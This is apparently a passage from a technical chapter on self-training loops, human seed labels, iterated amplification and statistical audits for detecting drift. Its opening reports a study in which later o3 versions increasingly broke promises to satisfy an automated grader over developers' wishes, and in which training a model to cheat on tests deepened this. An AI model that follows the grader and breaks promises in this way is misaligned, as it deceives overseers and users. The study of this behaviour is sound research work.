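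Even a large set of correct labels may not determine which target a student learns. A student that learns which proofs are sound gives the same answers as one that learns which proofs the examiners will pass, wherever the examiners are right. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to distinguish such models. The paper studies the *grader*, the automated process that scores a model's output in reinforcement learning.

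Researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set said that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other swapped the two preferences. Each copy then faced a task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. A model that follows its developers' wishes should break the promise less often when the documents say that the leadership prefers honesty, while a model that follows the grader should break it more often.

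| Version of OpenAI's o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. On average over 14 coding tests, later versions also sided more with the grader against users or developers, while choices between parties other than the grader changed little. The strength of this trend varied between tests. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points.

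The run that produced these versions of o3 aimed at capabilities, included no safety training, and used reinforcement learning rather than self-training. They are still direct evidence that training on scores can increasingly teach a model to follow the scorer instead of the people the scorer is supposed to represent.

Giving seed labels a high weight can help keep a student on target, but the benefit depends on the labels. If examiners make predictable mistakes when they first mark proofs, weighting those marks heavily rewards the student for predicting the examiners' marks, mistakes included. Labels are more useful on proofs that the examiners passed at first and failed after a longer check. The examiners were likely to pass these proofs even though they were unsound, so giving the corrected label a high weight favours the intended target of judging soundness.

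### Human judgement with help from the model

Longer checks are expensive, and some tasks are too large for one person. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed *iterated amplification*, which extends human judgement with copies of the model being trained. A person splits a question into smaller ones, the copies answer those, and the person combines the answers. The model then trains on the combined answer, which makes it a better assistant in the next round.

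An examiner who isn't sure about the 45 km/h solution could ask the model how long each half of the journey takes, get the answers "two hours" and "one hour", and divide 120 km by three hours to get 40 km/h. Each answer is easy to check. But if the examiner asks whether the average of 30 and 60 gives the car's average speed, the model will wrongly say yes, and the seed label will repeat the error.

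The person is meant to rely more on the model as training proceeds. At first the model's answers are random, so the person does all the work. Later the person mostly coordinates, and a very capable model might also choose the smaller questions. To save human effort, Christiano and colleagues train a second model to imitate the person's decisions, and most training labels come from this second model working with copies of the first.

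Models trained with the method learned five algorithmic tasks almost as quickly as models trained on correct answers. The method used tens of thousands of examples of how to split questions, while ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written program took the human's place, so the experiments don't show whether people can split up real problems or notice when an assistant's answer is wrong.

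A simple calculation shows what is at stake if the model suggests a verdict and the examiner sometimes accepts it without checking. Let a be the share of cases in which this happens. That share of the seeds' weight then carries the model's labels, so the real seed share is

w(1 − a).

With w = 0.5 and a self-bias of one point per round, the bias recursion gives a lasting error of 1 point when examiners are independent. The error rises to 2.3 points at a = 0.4 and 9 points at a = 0.8, even though the recorded seed share is still 0.5.

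The model's measured bias shrinks too. Examiners working alone pass 5% of careless averages, and the model passes 60%. With a = 0.4, assisted examiners pass 27%, so the measured bias falls from 55 points to 33. To estimate a, some examiners can mark the same solutions without seeing the suggestions:

a = (assisted rate − unassisted rate) / (model's rate − unassisted rate),

which gives (27 − 5)/(60 − 5) = 0.4 in this case.

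There is little direct evidence of how large a is in practice. The lexicographers who reviewed disputed word-sense labels with the models' suggestions highlighted on screen didn't simply follow them, but there was no comparison group that worked without the highlights. Canavan and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on human feedback made language models more convincing to people but no more accurate, which suggests that a could rise during training.

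Accepting suggestions can still make labels more accurate. If examiners alone misjudge 40% of long proofs and the model misjudges 10%, accepting its suggestions 80% of the time (a = 0.8) lowers the error in the seed labels to 16%. But the improvement comes from copying the model, so these labels can't correct its remaining errors. Examiners should stay more independent if the model only points to suspicious lines and leaves the verdict to them, provided they also read the lines it did not flag.

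### When the seeds cover 95% of inputs

Suppose the examiners can mark 95% of all solutions, and the other 5% are long proofs with no seed labels. The model judges 98% of the ordinary solutions correctly in every round. Its accuracy on the proofs starts at 90% and falls six points per round, because it accepts more and more faulty proofs that read well.

| Round | Ordinary solutions | Long proofs | All solutions | If half of the solutions are long proofs |
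|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 90% | 97.6% | 94% |
| 5 | 98% | 60% | 96.1% | 79% |
| 10 | 98% | 30% | 94.6% | 64% |

Agreement with the seed labels never changes, and overall accuracy falls by only three points. But the loop has failed at its main purpose if people wanted it for the proofs.

None of the trusted human labels are on long proofs, so giving those labels more weight improves the student model's judgment of long proofs only if it applies the same standard to them as to the solutions humans labelled. A student that can recognise a long proof may apply a different standard to it.

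A few careful labels on the proofs themselves could greatly reduce the lasting error. Suppose a panel spends a day on each of 20 proofs, while the model labels 450. If each label counts once, the bias recursion gives a lasting error of 6 × 450/20 = 135 points, which is too large to be a meaningful limit. Counting each of the panel's labels 22.5 times raises the seed share on the proofs to 0.5 and lowers the lasting error to 6 points. The effective sample size is then only about 77, so a few wrong verdicts from the panel would matter a great deal. If, on 40% of the proofs, the panel accepted the model's suggested verdict without checking it, the lasting error would be 14 points instead of 6.

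## Setting the weight and detecting drift with held-out labels

The panel spends a day on each proof, and the label can either train the student or test it. Once the student has trained on a label, nobody can tell whether it would have judged that proof correctly without the label. People who run a self-training loop therefore have to split their human labels between training and testing.

### Training, tuning and audit labels

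*Training labels* are the seeds used in the loss. Developers keep *tuning labels* out of the loss and use them to choose settings, such as the per-label weight r, the confidence threshold and the number of rounds. They use the *audit set* only to evaluate the self-training loop, not for training or tuning.

Training labels can't measure drift because the student may have memorised them, as Lee's network did. A student that had memorised the examiners' 1,000 marks would agree with them on every careless average in the seed set, even if it passed every one outside it. Agreement with the seeds is an equally poor guide for choosing r, because a higher r makes the student fit the seeds more closely whether or not it judges other solutions better. The highest weight would therefore usually be chosen.

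Tuning labels lose their value more gradually. If ten settings all have a true accuracy of 90%, 200 tuning labels give each measured accuracy a standard error (its typical chance error) of 2.1 points. If those errors were independent, the setting with the highest measured accuracy would appear about 3 points better than it is. Testing every setting on the same labels reduces this overestimate but doesn't remove it. An audit set becomes a tuning set as soon as somebody acts on its results. Shafayat and colleagues used about 170 held-out questions to decide when to stop training, so the model's measured accuracy on those questions at that point is probably slightly higher than its true accuracy.

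Every label held out for validation leaves one fewer seed label for training, a tradeoff that older research on image classifiers largely ignored. According to *DMT* (2020), most earlier work on CIFAR-10 tuned its settings on 5,000 labelled images, more than the labelled part of the training set. In *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, Oliver and colleagues (2018) trained several methods on 1,000 labelled house numbers and compared them using smaller validation sets of different sizes. They could tell some of the methods apart with 1,000 validation labels but not with 100, even when they looked only at differences between methods on the same images.

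If labels are scarce, it makes sense to try only a few weights. After choosing one, developers can add the tuning labels to the seeds for a final run, but they have to keep the audit set out.

### How much an audit can detect

If a model's true accuracy is p, its measured accuracy on n random audit labels has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). Suppose 2% of solutions are to problems in which a car drives at two speeds for equal times, so averaging the speeds is correct. A model that has learned to penalize averaging may mark these correct solutions wrong. The table assumes 90% accuracy on every kind of solution.

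| Random audit labels | Standard error, all solutions | Equal-time solutions included | Standard error on those |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.1 points | about 4 | 15 points |
| 1,000 | 0.95 points | about 20 | 6.7 points |
| 5,000 | 0.42 points | about 100 | 3.0 points |

If accuracy on the equal-time solutions fell from 90% to 60%, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.6 points, which an audit with 1,000 random labels would probably miss.

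Oliver and colleagues calculated that measuring an error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes nearly 20,000 labels. Their formula allows for the worst case. At 90% accuracy, the usual approximation gives about 3,500 labels, which is still more than most projects with few labels can hold out.

*DMT* tried to get a more informative score from 200 validation images by counting each correct answer as the probability the model gave it, instead of as 1. This is risky in self-training because the score would rise if the model merely grew more confident in answers it already got right.

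Oversampling equal-time solutions in the audit is a better remedy. Suppose the examiners mark 200 equal-time solutions and 800 others. If the model is right on 60% of the equal-time solutions, the standard error of its estimated accuracy on them falls from 11 points with 20 labels to 3.5 points with 200. To estimate overall accuracy, the examiners weight the two results by their true shares, 0.02 and 0.98. The standard error of that estimate rises only from 0.97 to 1.04 points.

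### Sampling by confidence and by disagreement

The examiners can do this only for groups they already suspect. For unknown weaknesses, they can divide solutions into bands by the model's confidence and sample from every band. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, simulated such audits of GPT-5.5 on 8,000 multiple-choice questions. With 200 labels, the typical error was 2.46 points when each band received labels in proportion to its size, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample. Giving every band the same number of labels raised the error to 4.56 points, because too many labels went to small bands and too few to large ones. The method requires random sampling within each band and weights that match the bands' sizes, but the model's confidence doesn't have to be accurate.

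Giving uncertain answers more than their proportional share of human labels can reduce or increase error. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* on 19 question-answering systems, using an automatic judge's scores. Compared with proportional sampling, the squared error fell for 13 systems and rose for six, with changes from −49.5% to +71.7%. In the worst case, the judge scored a group of answers as almost certainly well supported, so the rule cut that group's labels from 25 to 5, but people found only 77% of those answers supported. Confirmation bias produces the same kind of confident errors, so an audit of a self-training loop shouldn't neglect the model's high-confidence answers.

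Disagreement with people is a more direct clue. Suppose the model disagrees with the examiners' quick marks on 100 of 1,000 held-out solutions. A panel then checks 60 of those 100 and 90 of the other 900, and finds the model wrong on 36 and 1 of them. The estimated number of errors is

36 × (100/60) + 1 × (900/90) = 70,

an error rate of 7%. Without the weights it would be 37 out of 150, or 25%. The one undisputed error stands for ten, so finding none or two would have changed the estimate to 6% or 8%. That is imprecise, but leaving out the undisputed solutions would hide any shared errors, as it does when examiners review seeds.

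### Comparing rounds on the same solutions

Detecting drift takes fewer labels than measuring accuracy if every round's model marks the same audit solutions. Suppose 20 of 1,000 judgments change from right to wrong between two rounds, and 10 change from wrong to right. Accuracy has fallen by one percentage point, with a standard error of √30/1,000, or 0.55 points. If each round used a separate set of 1,000 solutions, the standard error would be about 1.3 points.

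Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, found the same advantage when people rated machine translations. Rating two systems on different texts instead of the same ones raised the variance of the comparison by 16% to 181% on average, depending on the data set.

A fixed audit set eventually goes out of date. If the loop moves on to harder problems, or the solutions become more polished, the set no longer covers them. Examiners can add some new solutions every round and have the earlier models mark those too, so that all the models are still compared on the same items.

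### What each signal can miss

| Signal | What a change may mean | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the audit set | The model judges these kinds of solution better or worse | Small groups, new kinds of input, errors the examiners share |
| Disagreement with training seeds | Self-labels are outweighing the seeds, or correcting wrong ones | Drift elsewhere, if the student has memorised the seeds |
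| Share of each class among the self-labels | The model's standard or the mix of inputs has moved | Errors in opposite directions that cancel out |
| Rising confidence without rising accuracy | Training is reinforcing the model's guesses | Drift that leaves average confidence unchanged |

Perfect agreement with the seed labels is a warning sign. If 5% of the seeds are wrong, a student that matches every one has learned the examiners' mistakes. Audit labels can be wrong too, and a perfect model would score only 95% on an audit set with 5% wrong labels. It is therefore worth having two examiners mark each audit solution without seeing the model's verdict.

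Class shares are easy to track because they need no human labels. If the model marks 9,000 new solutions each round and the share marked "sound" rises from 50% to 52%, the change is about 2.7 times its standard error and unlikely to be chance. It could still be that the students improved. Having both rounds' models mark the same 9,000 solutions rules out that explanation, and an examiner can then check a sample of the marks that changed.

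Confidence can also be measured without labels, but comparing it with accuracy requires them. Sumit and colleagues used 600 test questions, so a single round's accuracy has a standard error of about 2 points. The fall of 0.6 points they measured is therefore no evidence of lost knowledge.

In reinforcement learning, the model's own reward can rise while its accuracy collapses. In Shafayat and colleagues' long run, the reward for agreement jumped as accuracy on held-out questions fell. A measure of how far the model had moved from its starting point also jumped, so it could have warned of the collapse without labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar failure in a model whose reward came from an evaluator's answers to questions about its solutions. Late in training, the reward kept rising while accuracy dropped sharply. Stopping at the best validation accuracy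 avoided the drop but left the evaluator just as easy to exploit. Including true answers for as few as 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse.

Some failures are more gradual. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, rewarding probable answers made responses shorter and shorter, while majority voting degraded slowly and did not collapse within one pass through the data. Watching for unusually short responses would catch the first problem but probably miss the second.

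### Where new human labels help most

Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, studied how to divide a labelling budget among many tasks. For each task, they combine human labels with an AI's predictions by prediction-powered inference. If A is the variance that remains in the human labels after making the best use of the predictions, v is the task's importance and c is the cost of a label, the ideal number of labels is proportional to

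√(vA/c).

For example, a long proof may be four times as uncertain as an ordinary solution and take four times as long to mark. If both kinds are equally important, they should get the same number of labels.

Nobody knows A in advance, so Ye and colleagues estimate it as labels arrive and give each new label to the task where it should reduce the error most for its cost. They overestimate A for tasks with few labels so that a lucky early sample doesn't make a hard task look easy. The method matched an even split with up to 22.7% fewer labels in simulations with 100 tasks, and up to 4.5% fewer in a real survey of 68 questions. The savings grow when tasks differ more. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) similarly finds that uneven sampling saves most when a model predicts people's ratings well in some areas and poorly in others.

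An automatic judge can also reduce the number of human labels needed to compare models. Gao and colleagues show that, with plenty of automatic scores, the share of labels saved is about the square of the correlation between human and automatic score differences, so a correlation of 0.3 saves only 9%. Using the judge alone is dangerous. With one language-model judge, 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference only about 30% of the time.

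A judge that is usually right may still not reduce the number of human labels needed. Choi and colleagues had each of eight models judge the other seven, and used human labels to measure each judge's error rates. Even under ideal conditions, only 6 of the 56 pairs needed fewer human labels than a direct audit. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but correcting its verdicts would have taken four times as many human labels as auditing the answers directly. The correction divides by the difference between the judge's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, so the result is very noisy when the judge accepts too many wrong answers. Prediction-powered inference avoids this by giving a poor judge little weight.

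Liu and colleagues found that such corrections add little if the sampling already uses the judge's scores. When they divided the answers into ten score bands and sampled proportionally from each, even the best linear correction reduced the squared error by only another 1% to 5%. Proportional sampling from score bands, followed by a weighted average of the human labels, is therefore a sensible starting point.

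When the aim is to pick the best of several models, labels should go to comparisons between closely matched models. In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 comparisons among ten models, with a reward model in place of human raters. Choosing comparisons at random established the best model in 38% of trials. Concentrating on models that might still be the best raised this to 52%, and adding an automatic judge's predictions raised it to 74%.

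Targeted sampling requires the analysis to weight each comparison by the inverse of its chance of selection. Without these weights, intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time did so as little as 40% of the time. Some random sampling must also continue. Sargent and colleagues prove that if the chance of checking a pair of models falls to zero, an imperfect judge can't make up for the missing human labels. In a separate simulation, their method cut evaluation costs by 53% with a perfect judge, 14% with a mediocre one and almost nothing with an uninformative one.

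### Choosing between three weights

The following numbers are illustrative. The examiners have 1,000 training seeds, and the model adds 9,000 self-labels per round. Developers run the loop for five rounds with each of three per-label weights and test the final students on the same 1,000 held-out solutions, 200 of which are equal-time. The last column weights the two groups by their true shares.

| Per-label weight r | Seed share w | Equal-time solutions (200) | Other solutions (800) | Overall accuracy |
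|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 61% | 92.0% | 91.4% |
| 9 | 0.5 | 82% | 91.5% | 91.3% |
| 36 | 0.8 | 84% | 88.5% | 88.4% |

Overall accuracy slightly favours r = 1, but the two lower weights are practically tied. On the equal-time solutions, the student with r = 9 gets 50 right that the student with r = 1 gets wrong, and gets 8 wrong that the student with r = 1 gets right. Its accuracy on them is therefore 21 points higher, with a standard error of 3.5 points. An ordinary random audit would have contained only about 20 of these solutions, giving a standard error of about 11 points.

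Raising r from 9 to 36 gains 2 points on the equal-time solutions, but this gain may not be real, since its standard error is 2.4 if the two students disagree on 24 of them. It loses 3 points on the other solutions, and this loss is probably real, since its standard error is 0.9 if the students disagree on 56 of those.

These results support r = 9, unless the examiners care only about the total number of errors. In that case r = 1 is just as good, because equal-time solutions are so rare. If an error on an equal-time solution matters even 1.2 times as much as any other error, r = 9 is better than r = 1. For r = 36 to be best, such an error would have to matter more than 70 times as much, even if the 2-point gain were real.

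The trend supports the same conclusion. Suppose the first-round students scored 80%, 83% and 84% on the same equal-time solutions. With r = 1, accuracy has dropped by 19 points in four rounds and may well keep falling, while with r = 9 it has dropped by only one point. If the loop will run for much longer, this difference matters more than the tie in overall accuracy.

Because the developers used these 1,000 labels to choose r, they need new audit solutions to check later rounds. They might also try a higher weight for the equal-time seeds alone, which could raise accuracy on equal-time solutions without lowering it on the rest the way r = 36 did.
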